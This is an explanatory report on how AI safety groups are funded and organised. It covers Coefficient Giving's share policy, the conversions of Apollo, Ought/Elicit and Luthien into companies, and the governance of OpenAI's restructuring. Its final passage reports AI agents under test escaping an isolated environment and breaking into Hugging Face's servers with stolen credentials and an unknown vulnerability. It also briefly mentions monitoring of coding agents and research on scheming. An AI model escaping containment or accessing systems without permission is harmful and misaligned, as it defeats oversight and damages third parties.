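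Coefficient still has some interest in how the shares perform, because the malaria charity is one of its main grantees. In August 2026, it announced $212 million for the charity's work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, part of a $276 million joint grant with the charity evaluator GiveWell (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the shares did very well, Coefficient could give the charity less and spend the difference elsewhere. But this incentive is weak. The Against Malaria Foundation estimates that it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, so money from the shares would probably add to Coefficient's grants rather than replace them.

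The policy covers shares from Coefficient's own investments but not its donors' personal holdings, where the larger conflicts lie. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, according to the forum discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. Austin Chen of Manifund suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and major AI safety donor, both have much of their wealth tied to AI, but gives no figures (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026).

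Coefficient also hopes to advise new donors, and many of the richest prospects work for AI developers. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and as likely to be one of two main channels for the new money. Such a funder might hesitate to back a campaign that Anthropic's staff disliked, even if it owned no Anthropic shares. The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same few companies whether they give it themselves or their founders and employees do.

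Staff can also have conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to disclose close relationships and relevant financial interests. Its lawyers can then recommend an independent reviewer or remove the grantmaker from the case. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. These rules are sensible, but outsiders can't see the disclosures and have to trust Coefficient to apply the rules well.

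Giving away shares also means giving up control. Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public benefit, and the shareholder will now be a malaria charity. Its trustees must act for the charity's own purposes, and a higher sale price would fund more bed nets. If the charity owned 20% of a company that monitors AI agents, it would receive $40 million from a $200 million sale to a buyer who plans to drop the safety work, but $30 million from a $150 million sale to a more careful buyer. The trustees would have a strong reason to prefer the first sale. Coefficient could guard against this by writing safety terms into the investment agreement and keeping the right to enforce them itself. Without such terms, the policy protects Coefficient's independence but reduces its influence over the company.

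### Tallinn and Macroscopic keep their shares

Jaan Tallinn both makes grants and invests in start-ups. His grants mostly go through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises recommendations for donors and has little money of its own. According to Manifund, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million towards the 115 grants in the fund's main 2026 round, and Moskovitz is paying the rest. Tallinn's investments, including one in Anthropic, are made with his own money, so they don't have to meet the rules for charitable foundations.

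Replying in the *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* discussion, a commenter who appears to be Tallinn calls the policy "invest (in startups) and redistribute". The commenter concedes that it works badly if transformative AI arrives very soon, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. Chen notes that Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, which should make its shares easier to sell.

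Keeping the shares leaves Tallinn with a conflict of interest that Coefficient's policy would remove. But his giving has not obviously served him financially. His stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce the value of an AI developer.

A harder objection is about the effects of the investment itself. According to another comment in the same discussion, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and venture capital would probably have funded Anthropic anyway. A further comment is about whether the safety work at such companies makes up for the extra competition they create. If Anthropic would have raised the same sum anyway, Tallinn did little harm by investing, but also little good beyond the profits he can now give away and whatever influence he had as a shareholder.

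Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, both makes grants and invests for profit in the fields it cares about. It plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, in grants of $100,000 to $15 million, and its investments include Apollo Research. As a nonprofit, it can put any gains back into grants, so the same money may do good first as an investment and later as a grant. But it also has a grant programme in AI governance, and Apollo would probably win more business if governments required outside testing. Coefficient's policy is meant to prevent this conflict of interest. Macroscopic could reduce it by disclosing its stake in Apollo whenever it funds work on testing rules.

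### Venture funds and programmes for companies

Some venture funds choose companies partly for their effect on safety. In mid-2025, the *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, where the investor Geoff Ralston mentors founders, was offering start-ups $100,000 through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), which turns into shares when the company next sells stock. The fund's money would convert at a valuation of no more than $10 million. Under the most common version of the contract, that gives the fund at least 1% of the company before the new investors come in. If those investors valued the company at $50 million before adding their money, the fund's stake would be worth about $500,000.

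A SAFE is much simpler for a founder than a foundation grant, because the founder doesn't have to prove a charitable purpose or keep a separate account. But the SAFE doesn't oblige the company to keep working on safety. The fund's main safeguard is its choice of founders, and later investors may not share its priorities.

Other funders offer a mixture of grants and investments. Unless otherwise stated, the details here come from Manifund, as of 1 November 2026.

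| Funder | What a company can get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, through Tailwind | $200,000 to over $200 million | A charitable purpose and, in practice, PBC status, according to its own guidance |
| Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations | An investment of up to $5 million, sometimes much more | Seed grants of up to $3 million are for nonprofits |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | A seed grant of $20,000 to $200,000 | For-profits only in some cases |
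| Mercor AI Safety Fund, run by a company that supplies experts to AI developers | A share of $5 million for research costs | PBCs and small start-ups that don't sell AI training data |
| AI Forge, a US government research programme | No direct award in the current round | Open to US universities |

A funder can influence an organisation's legal form without requiring a particular one. For example, Halcyon's published terms would allow a founder to raise $5 million for a company but not for a nonprofit.

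A few programmes require participants to be companies, including Seldon Lab, which supports start-ups working on AI safety and security. Investors that make their money from shares have a reason for this rule, since a nonprofit has no shares to sell. But a research group may have to become a company before it has done much to test its first idea, in order to get mentoring and a small investment. As with Luthien, the programme's rules can then help to decide the group's legal form permanently.

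### Government money

Governments have less reason to care whether a founder gets rich, provided they get the research they paid for. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the best example in this field. At its launch in July 2025, the British government advertised research grants and computing time, as well as venture capital from private backers for commercial work on alignment. A founder could therefore seek a grant or investment through the same programme.

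Manifund names Halcyon, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers. An evaluator with strict rules on funding would want to know how much influence the AI developers among these backers have, even though a government institute runs the selection.

### Why do so few companies get grants?

Foundations hesitate to use unusual forms of support for other recipients as well as companies. Anderson and Brown (2026) observe in *A grant isn't always the right tool* that only a small fraction of foundations in any field use program-related investments. Plausible reasons for funders to avoid companies include the legal work, a reluctance to make founders rich, and the fear of conflicts of interest.

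Of these reasons, funders regularly cite only the legal work. Coefficient mentioned logistics in its earlier call and complexity in the guidance for Tailwind. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy, according to Manifund. The fund's grants were typically $10,000 to $150,000, so legal fees could have taken up a large share of a grant to a company.

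Foundation money has drawbacks for companies as well. Stanford Law School (2025) advises founders who accept it to track the hours their employees spend on the project and to measure the project's impact as well as its spending. It also warns that the money can arrive late. A start-up with investors ready to fund it this month may reasonably decide not to apply.

Legal fees alone can't explain Coefficient's behaviour. It makes very large grants, and it has invested in companies in other fields, so it evidently knows how to handle the paperwork. Longterm Wiki's *Kainomyx* records an $899,999 investment in a company developing malaria drugs, which followed an earlier one in 2021. An Open Philanthropy newsletter lists another investment, in *The Argument*, which publishes journalism on economic growth.

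Staff time is probably the bigger obstacle. Coefficient Giving calls it the main limit on its impact. Manifund estimates that about 75 Coefficient staff work on AI and that they will give away $1 billion in 2026. That is about $13 million per person, or roughly $270,000 for each week of work. If funding a company takes a week more staff time than funding a nonprofit, it could delay a good-sized grant to someone else. This overstates the delay somewhat, because lawyers and grantmakers do different jobs, but it shows why even a rich funder might care about a little extra complexity.

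Funders' reluctance to enrich founders seems to affect how they fund companies more than whether they do. A grant for a company's product is a gift to its owners, whereas an investment returns part of the gain to charity. Coefficient gives this as one of its reasons for investing. It also encourages founders to pay themselves properly, so it does not object to people earning well from safety work. The PBC condition also suggests that private profit is not its main worry, because a PBC can pay dividends like any other company.

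Conflicts of interest are a much better explanation for funders' past caution about investments than for the shortage of grants, because a funder that makes a grant owns no part of the company. Coefficient now gives the shares away and expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, so the next year or two should show how much that caution mattered.

Companies may also get few grants because they need them less. Tailwind looks for work that markets won't pay for, and a company that can attract venture capital has trouble showing that a grant would change anything. The same applies to investments, which makes Coefficient's offer to refer some companies to other investors reasonable. Lists of grants don't show how many companies were turned down or never applied, so outsiders can't separate these causes with confidence. On the available evidence, administrative cost best explains the behaviour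 of small funders. For Coefficient, scarce staff time and companies' access to other funding seem at least as important as the law.

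## What happens when a safety nonprofit becomes a company?

The founders of a nonprofit cannot simply turn it into a company they own. Its code, data, name and cash are charitable assets and have to stay in charitable use. Apollo Research, Luthien and Elicit each set up a new company to take over the work, though people in the field call this "converting". A new company has to pay fair market value to buy or license anything the charity owns. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* defines this as the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if neither had to trade and both knew the relevant facts.

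That price is hard to establish when the people who run the charity also own the buyer. Tax law has special rules for this situation.

### Private inurement and the tax on insiders

When a charity's earnings or assets go to insiders for less than fair value, lawyers call it private inurement. According to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 65* (2024), the only penalty the tax code specifically provided before 1996 was to revoke the charity's exemption. That punished the charity and let the insider keep the money. Section 4958, which Congress added that year, taxes the insider instead, though the IRS can still revoke the exemption in serious cases.

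The tax falls on the "excess benefit", which is the value the insider received minus the value the insider gave in return. According to the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*, the insider owes 25% of the excess, and another 200% if the excess isn't paid back with interest in time. A manager who knowingly approved the deal can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000.

Insiders include voting directors, chief executives, finance chiefs and their families. Founding the charity also counts towards insider status. A company is an insider too if such people hold more than 35% of its votes, as the founders of a new start-up usually do. Someone who resigns before the sale is still an insider if they held such a position in the previous five years.

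Founders can protect themselves by having directors with no conflict of interest approve the terms in advance, rely on good evidence of value such as an independent appraisal, and record their reasons at the time. The IRS then presumes that the price was fair unless it can produce enough evidence to discredit the appraisal.

The rules apply differently to a project under a fiscal sponsor. If the project is a small part of the sponsor's work, its founders may not be insiders, because the test is influence over the whole organisation. The sponsor still has to get a fair price for the project's assets, since giving them away would confer a private benefit. But the sponsor's board is more likely to be independent of the founders.

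The IRS has lost at least one large case of this kind. In 1995 the Caracci family, who ran three tax-exempt home-nursing agencies in Mississippi, transferred all the agencies' assets to new companies the family owned. The companies paid no cash but took over the agencies' debts. The IRS decided the assets were worth $18.5 million more than the debts and demanded over $250 million in tax. The Tax Court reduced the bill to about $70 million, and the Fifth Circuit cancelled it in *Caracci v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2006). The agencies had been losing money for years, and two appraisals made at the time of the transfer had valued their assets below their debts.

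The case suggests that a careful appraisal before the sale is a strong defence. The case is a less reliable guide to what an AI safety group is worth. Almost all the agencies' income came from public insurance that paid no more than their costs, so they could not make a profit either as nonprofits or as companies. But a safety group that has given its work away may be able to charge a lot for it once it becomes a company.

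### The steps of a conversion

The board decides first. Under IRS rules, directors have a conflict of interest if they or their relatives gain from the deal, or if they work for someone who does. A founder can answer the other directors' questions but must leave before those directors debate and vote. Small charities often have only a few directors, so the board may need to recruit someone independent before it can decide. The board should also consider whether to sell at all, and whether anyone else would pay more.

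After the valuation, the charity can sell the assets or license them. Investors usually prefer a sale, because the company then controls the assets it depends on. Under a licence, the charity keeps ownership and could end the arrangement if the company broke its terms, for example by no longer publishing safety results. The company can pay in cash, in shares or by taking on the charity's debts.

Unspent grants stay with the charity. If a donor gave money for a project that is moving to the company, the charity has to agree a new use with the donor or offer to return the money. It can also pay the company to finish the work, under the usual rules for grants to companies. Donors who gave without restrictions usually have no right to approve the sale, but a charity that wants their support again would be wise to tell them about it early.

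Some states also require notice to the attorney general. In California, a charity must give 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all its assets outside its usual activities, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5913*. The California Attorney General's *California Code of Regulations* sets the threshold at 75% of the value of the charity's assets, and a charity cannot avoid it by splitting one sale into several. If an insider might benefit, the notice must give the price, the estimated fair value and any alternatives the board rejected. The notice normally goes into a public file.

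The threshold can exclude the sale that matters most. If a charity with $2 million in cash sells code worth $500,000, the code is only 20% of its assets, so this rule requires no notice, even if the sale leaves the charity with nothing to do. If the charity had only $100,000 in cash, the same code would be 83% of its assets and the rule would apply.

The charity doesn't own its staff, so they resign and sign contracts with the company. Anyone who works for both has to divide their time and pay between the two, or donations could end up paying for the company's product. The charity can then carry on with other work, go dormant, or close and distribute its assets for another exempt purpose.

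### Apollo Research

Apollo's founders raised the possibility of a company from the start. In their May 2023 launch post, *Announcing Apollo Research*, they said they expected to leave their fiscal sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities, within 6 to 12 months. They might then form a public benefit corporation, depending on how much philanthropic money was available and whether they found a product that both sold and improved safety. They were "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives" and said that ideally philanthropic or public money would pay for everything.

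Donors then paid for much of Apollo's early work. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* describes a further grant of $2,178,700, for a total of about $3.7 million.

Apollo Research announced the change on 20 January 2026, more than two and a half years after its launch. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, gave a more specific reason in *The case for AGI safety products*. He expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital would supply money faster than philanthropy.

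These reasons differ a little from those of 2023. The founders then saw a company as something they might need if donations fell short. By 2026 they argued that a company was the better way to carry out the mission. They may well have been right, since AI agents had become common enough for businesses to want tools to monitor them. But the launch post had told supporters only that a company was possible, and that the founders would prefer to do without one.

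Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted and paid the nonprofit the assessed price. It did not publish the price, the name of the firm or a list of what it bought. The venture fund Fifty Years led the first investment round, joined by investors including Macroscopic and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. Apollo said investors had offered more money than it accepted, but did not say how much it raised.

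Apollo also said it would build its product with a separate team and keep expanding its research. Philanthropy would continue to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

Its most unusual safeguard is a pair of "mission seats" on the board. The holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of AI progress. He held the third of the board's three seats at the time of the announcement. If the board grows to six seats, the sixth will be the other mission seat.

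A mission director can see the company's plans, argue against them and resign in protest. These powers are useful, particularly for someone already known in the AI safety field. But one director out of three, or two out of six, cannot block a decision made by majority vote. The announcement gave no details of who appoints mission directors, who can remove them or whether they can veto anything. Without a veto or protection from removal, they would be better able to warn people about a decision than to prevent it.

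Apollo also left the nonprofit's future open. It said only that the remaining money would serve the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting other work on evaluations or the science of scheming. It was still working on further governance measures. Apollo Research's *Our blog* lists five later posts up to 1 October 2026, and none is about the nonprofit's future or the governance measures.

The business has developed faster. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company had opened a San Francisco office and was promoting Watcher, a tool that blocks or redirects coding agents when they do something undesirable and lets companies study past failures. The monitoring team has a research group and a product group that share their results, and Apollo intends to publish monitoring research regularly. Its separate scheming researchers now put studying how scheming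 might arise in future models first and evaluations second. Apollo still tests models for developers, and later in the year it began its pilot inside OpenAI.

### Elicit and Luthien

Elicit came out of Ought, a nonprofit laboratory that studied how machine learning could help people reason. In an online question-and-answer session, *AMA Ought*, Ought told supporters that it might launch more commercial products to make Elicit pay for itself. In September 2023, it sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation (Ought, 2023).

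| | Ought and Elicit, 2023 | Apollo, 2026 | Luthien, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason given | Raising money to expand Elicit | Growing demand and the need for scale | Slow grants, a fast market and a programme open only to companies |
| How the company got its intellectual property | Bought it after an independent valuation | Bought it after an independent valuation | The founders assigned their work directly to it |
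| What the nonprofit received | It now holds shares in Elicit | The assessed price | Nothing, since Luthien says no transfer was needed |
| Announced protection for the mission | PBC status | PBC status and one mission director out of three | PBC status, extra votes for the founders and an unfilled mission seat |
| Nonprofit afterwards | Almost dormant | Undecided when the company launched | No plans announced |

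Ought closely followed the protective steps in the tax rules. Three directors with no interest in the new company, Elicit, approved the sale, with an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers. They also thought the deal was financially prudent for Ought because of the shares it would hold. Most staff moved to Elicit, and Ought said it might resume its own work if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

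According to Ought's tax return, which the data site Siviq reproduces, founder Andreas Stuhlmüller was the charity's sole member until May 2023, so he alone could elect directors and vote on a sale of substantially all its assets. That month the charity changed its bylaws to give those powers to the board, and Owen Cotton-Barratt joined as a director. Stuhlmüller stepped down as chief executive in August and went on to run Elicit. The change was necessary for a credible sale, since a founder should not have the deciding vote on selling a charity's work to his own company. The other two directors had served for years while he had the power to choose the board, but they had no financial interest in the deal.

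Elicit launched as a company with a great deal that the charity had built, including more than 200,000 monthly users. It raised $9 million in a round that Fifty Years also led. According to ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, donors had contributed about $14.6 million to Ought up to February 2024, or about $11.1 million after a $3.5 million reversal of an earlier donation. Ought's cash fell by a similar amount that year, so it probably gave the money back, although the tax return lists no reason for the reversal.

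Donors can't tell from these accounts whether Ought got a good price. The return lists no income from selling assets and no Elicit shares on the balance sheet. Accounting rules may explain why neither appears, but outsiders don't know how much of Elicit the charity owns. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) recommended $358,000 in general support that July, less than three months before the spin-off became public. A donor at that stage would want to know that a sale was coming and whether the grant would stay with the charity.

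Luthien was younger, and its conversion was simpler. Its reasons for converting included Seldon Lab's rule against nonprofits and its own complaint that grants moved more slowly than the market for coding agents. It contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and settled what to do with their money case by case.

Luthien says it had no intellectual property to transfer, because its founders had assigned their work directly to the company when they incorporated it. This avoids a valuation if the nonprofit never owned the work. Charities that copy the approach should check whether they own the work, because an employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs.

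Luthien's charter allows an outside body to elect a mission director, but the founders have put off filling the seat and set no deadline. The founders' shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company (at exactly an eighth, their 7 × 1/8 = 7/8 equals everyone else's votes). Their majority protects the mission from investors, but not from the founders if they change their minds.

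### What is a research group worth?

The valuation is the hardest step, because an appraiser can value code much more easily than a reputation. Suppose a charity has spent $6 million in donations over three years on testing AI models, and its founders want to start a company. The experts in the Caracci case agreed on three standard approaches to value:

- **Cost:** Five engineers on $200,000 a year could rebuild the code and data in six months, for $500,000.
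- **Income:** The tests might earn $150,000 a year for three years before newer models make them obsolete. At a discount rate of 20%, that is worth about $316,000 today.
- **Market:** There are hardly any sales of similar code to compare.

The appraiser settles on $500,000, and the company pays it. Investors then value the company at $15 million and put in $5 million, which gives them 25% of a company now worth $20 million. The founders and staff own the other 75%, worth $15 million on paper, while the charity has $500,000.

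Most of the gain goes to the people who received the founding shares. Investors paid for their stake, so they gain only if the price was too low. The charity gains nothing more, however well the company does.

Not all of the $15 million came from the charity. Investors are mainly paying for what the team will do next, and a charity cannot sell its employees' skills or their willingness to work. But it may own a well-known name, contracts with developers and unpublished data. In the Caracci case, even the family's expert valued the agencies' operating certificates and workforce at $2.1 million to $3.4 million. So an appraisal that covers only code can leave out valuable assets.

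The next table shows what happens if the company paid the charity $500,000 for assets worth more than that. The taxes apply only if the company is an insider and the IRS can prove the higher value.

| Share of the $15 million due to assets the charity owned | Fair price | Underpayment | First tax (25%) | Further tax if uncorrected (200%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $750,000 | $250,000 | $62,500 | $500,000 |
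| 10% | $1.5 million | $1 million | $250,000 | $2 million |
| 25% | $3.75 million | $3.25 million | $812,500 | $6.5 million |

Founders can reasonably reply that donors paid for research and got it, often in published form that anyone can use. Staff also helped build Apollo's value. Apollo said at its launch that its salaries were below competitive levels, so part of its reputation came from people who could have earned more elsewhere. It also told its funders early that it might become a company, and let an outside firm set the price. If a company can reduce risk on a scale that a charity could not, donors who cared about that risk have been well served even without shares.

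This answers the charge that founders have taken charitable property, provided the valuation covered everything that moved to the company. It doesn't show that donors got the best deal they could have. One way to estimate the gap is to ask what investors would pay for an equally talented team with no track record. If they would pay $8 million, the record built with donations accounts for about $7 million of the $15 million valuation. Some of that belongs to individual researchers, who would take their reputations to any employer. A charity's board should be bargaining over the rest, and $500,000 looks low for it.

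A board can deal with some of this uncertainty by taking shares instead of cash. In the example, $500,000 of shares at the investors' price would be 2.5% of the company. If the company later sold for $200 million without issuing more shares, the charity would receive $5 million. If the company failed, the charity would receive nothing, so one that needs cash to finish its work might prefer a mixture of cash and shares. Ought holds shares and could benefit in this way. OpenAI's nonprofit also ended up with a stake, on a far larger scale.

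Funders could also have founders settle on a legal form before the group has anything to sell. Hobbhahn suggests paying for a six-month trial period, after which the money would become a donation if the founders choose a nonprofit, or shares if they choose a company.

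## What did OpenAI's nonprofit keep when the company restructured?

OpenAI moved its work from a charity into a company in two steps. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and in October 2025 that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation worth about $500 billion. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated over the second step for months, which produced a signed, public agreement on what the charity would keep. Supporters of Apollo and Ought never had an agreement like this to read.

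### The charity and the profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits everyone. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

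The 2019 subsidiary offered investors a share of its profits up to a cap, which was 100 times their investment for the first investors. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary and was entitled to any profits above the cap. One of these first investors who put in $10 million, for example, could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $600 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $5 billion, the nonprofit would get $4 billion.

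OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Both points come from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors had gone. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run the company without the employees and investors who wanted him to stay. The nonprofit still had all its formal powers, so Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* overstates the legal position when it argues that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least that month. But after 2023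 few people can have expected the board to prevail in another such dispute.

### The plan that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI's December 2024 proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports put the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates at 9 to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

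Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the deal. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Delaware credits this change to pressure from Jennings and from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) said that it had met its legal obligations and would continue to, and that many of its critics' legal arguments failed once the facts were clear.

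Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the new structure would let the company raise the capital its mission required, while the nonprofit's resources grew with the business. He put the nonprofit's stake at more than $100 billion. The final stake was worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the shares. The nonprofit also took a new name, the OpenAI Foundation.

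### Control through the Class N shares

The Foundation's power over the company does not come from its 26% stake. It comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. The memorandum that Bonta's office and OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025, published by the California Department of Justice (2025), sets out what the holder of these shares can do. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

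- change the mission in its charter
- change its corporate governance guidelines
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote for directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The Foundation can also remove the company's directors. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the PBC's charter, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director too, though the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation's ordinary shares make such a vote harder to win. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, its opponents need about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74). If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, they would need only two-thirds.

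Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives the state time to go to court before the deal closes, but it doesn't give the state a veto.

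### Who decides about safety?

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is much stronger than the usual PBC balancing duty in the Delaware statute.

The rule applies only to decisions about safety or security. Deciding whether to release a model that helps people build weapons clearly counts, but deciding whether to lobby against a law on safety testing may not. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying. On other matters, OpenAI's directors are as free to balance competing interests as the directors of any other PBC.

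The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require changes or halt a release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company in effect gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the same papers as the directors.

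These are real powers, but outsiders cannot see their exact limits. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the committee's authority, and Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that OpenAI had not published the resolution. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, but the memorandum doesn't require the committee to publish its decisions.

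Several smaller terms help the Foundation. The company must give it the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Most of the company's directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who qualifies.

| | Nonprofit, 2015 | Capped-profit subsidiary, 2019 | PBC, 2025 |
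|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the AI work | The nonprofit | A subsidiary that the nonprofit manages | The PBC's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| What investors can earn | Nothing, as there are none | Up to a cap | No limit |
| What the nonprofit can earn | Any surplus | Its own stake and everything above the caps | 26% of the shares and a warrant for more |
| What comes first | The mission | The mission | The mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
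| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | The PBC, subject to the Foundation's powers |

### Was 26% a good price for the cap?

The nonprofit's ordinary stake in the old subsidiary was only about 2%, according to 2023 press reports cited in Not For Private Gain. Its claim on profits above the caps was more valuable. The Foundation exchanged that claim for its new shares and a warrant, which will give it an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

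The value of the old claim depends on the total investors could earn before reaching their caps, and OpenAI has not published that total either. Suppose the caps of all investors and employees added up to $2 trillion, and the company eventually paid out its whole value.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's 26%, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
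| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $702 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these figures, the Foundation is far better off unless OpenAI becomes worth more than about $2.7 trillion. But the cap was meant for outcomes above that value. If the company ends up worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, the old claim has the higher expected value once the chance of $10 trillion exceeds about 4%. The warrant would raise that threshold, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

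Anyone who expects AGI soon will probably think the chance is higher than 4%, and OpenAI's founders started it because they took AGI seriously. Their best reply is that investors would not have supplied enough capital under the caps for the company to reach $10 trillion. That may be true, but the public financial terms can't show what would have happened.

The warrant could also affect safety decisions, because the Foundation has the power to stop a release. Not For Private Gain points out that a reward for tenfold growth within 15 years gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed.

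### Nine directors with two jobs

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. When the Foundation's board decides whether to appoint or remove the company's directors, most of its members are therefore deciding on their own seats.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile one-year review by campaigners, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the agreed minimum about six weeks before the deadline. That is clearly correct under Delaware's terms, which require two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's terms are less clear, because they require "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, appointing a newcomer would not be enough. The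 campaigners don't read it that way, and the looser reading fits Delaware's version, but a term this important should not have been ambiguous.

Christiano is a strong choice for a board whose main remaining job is to oversee safety. But two directors out of 11 cannot win a vote on their own. The two other directors who joined in 2026, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards.

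The campaigners also object to directors' outside investments. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. The campaigners say Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. These ties don't prove that OpenAI got a bad deal, but they show why it matters that the company's own board decides which directors are independent.

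### Has safety left the mission?

The mission statement on OpenAI's tax return no longer includes the word "safely", but the agreements don't support the campaigners' broader claim that safety was removed from the mission. California's memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and gives the company the same mission, which Delaware describes as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. The charter's rule on safety decisions also goes further than the word "safely" did.

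The change still matters a little, because most people will read the short version, and a nonprofit that wanted to reassure the public about safety had no obvious reason to shorten that part.

OpenAI has also closed several teams that worked on safety or on the mission. *OpenAI Report Card*, which was written by campaigners, lists four: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Its summary dates all four closures to after the restructuring, but its details spread them over roughly two years. Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed in 2024, before the agreements existed. A company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, so a list of closures doesn't show how much safety research OpenAI still does. The Preparedness closure is the most worrying, because the report places it just before the worst accident in OpenAI's history.

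They also claim that the California memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly, but it contains no such clause. The Foundation can demand staff and resources from the company, but the memorandum doesn't require it to do so for the committee. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that part-time directors could not supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

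### California sues the company and the charity

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It admitted that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers.

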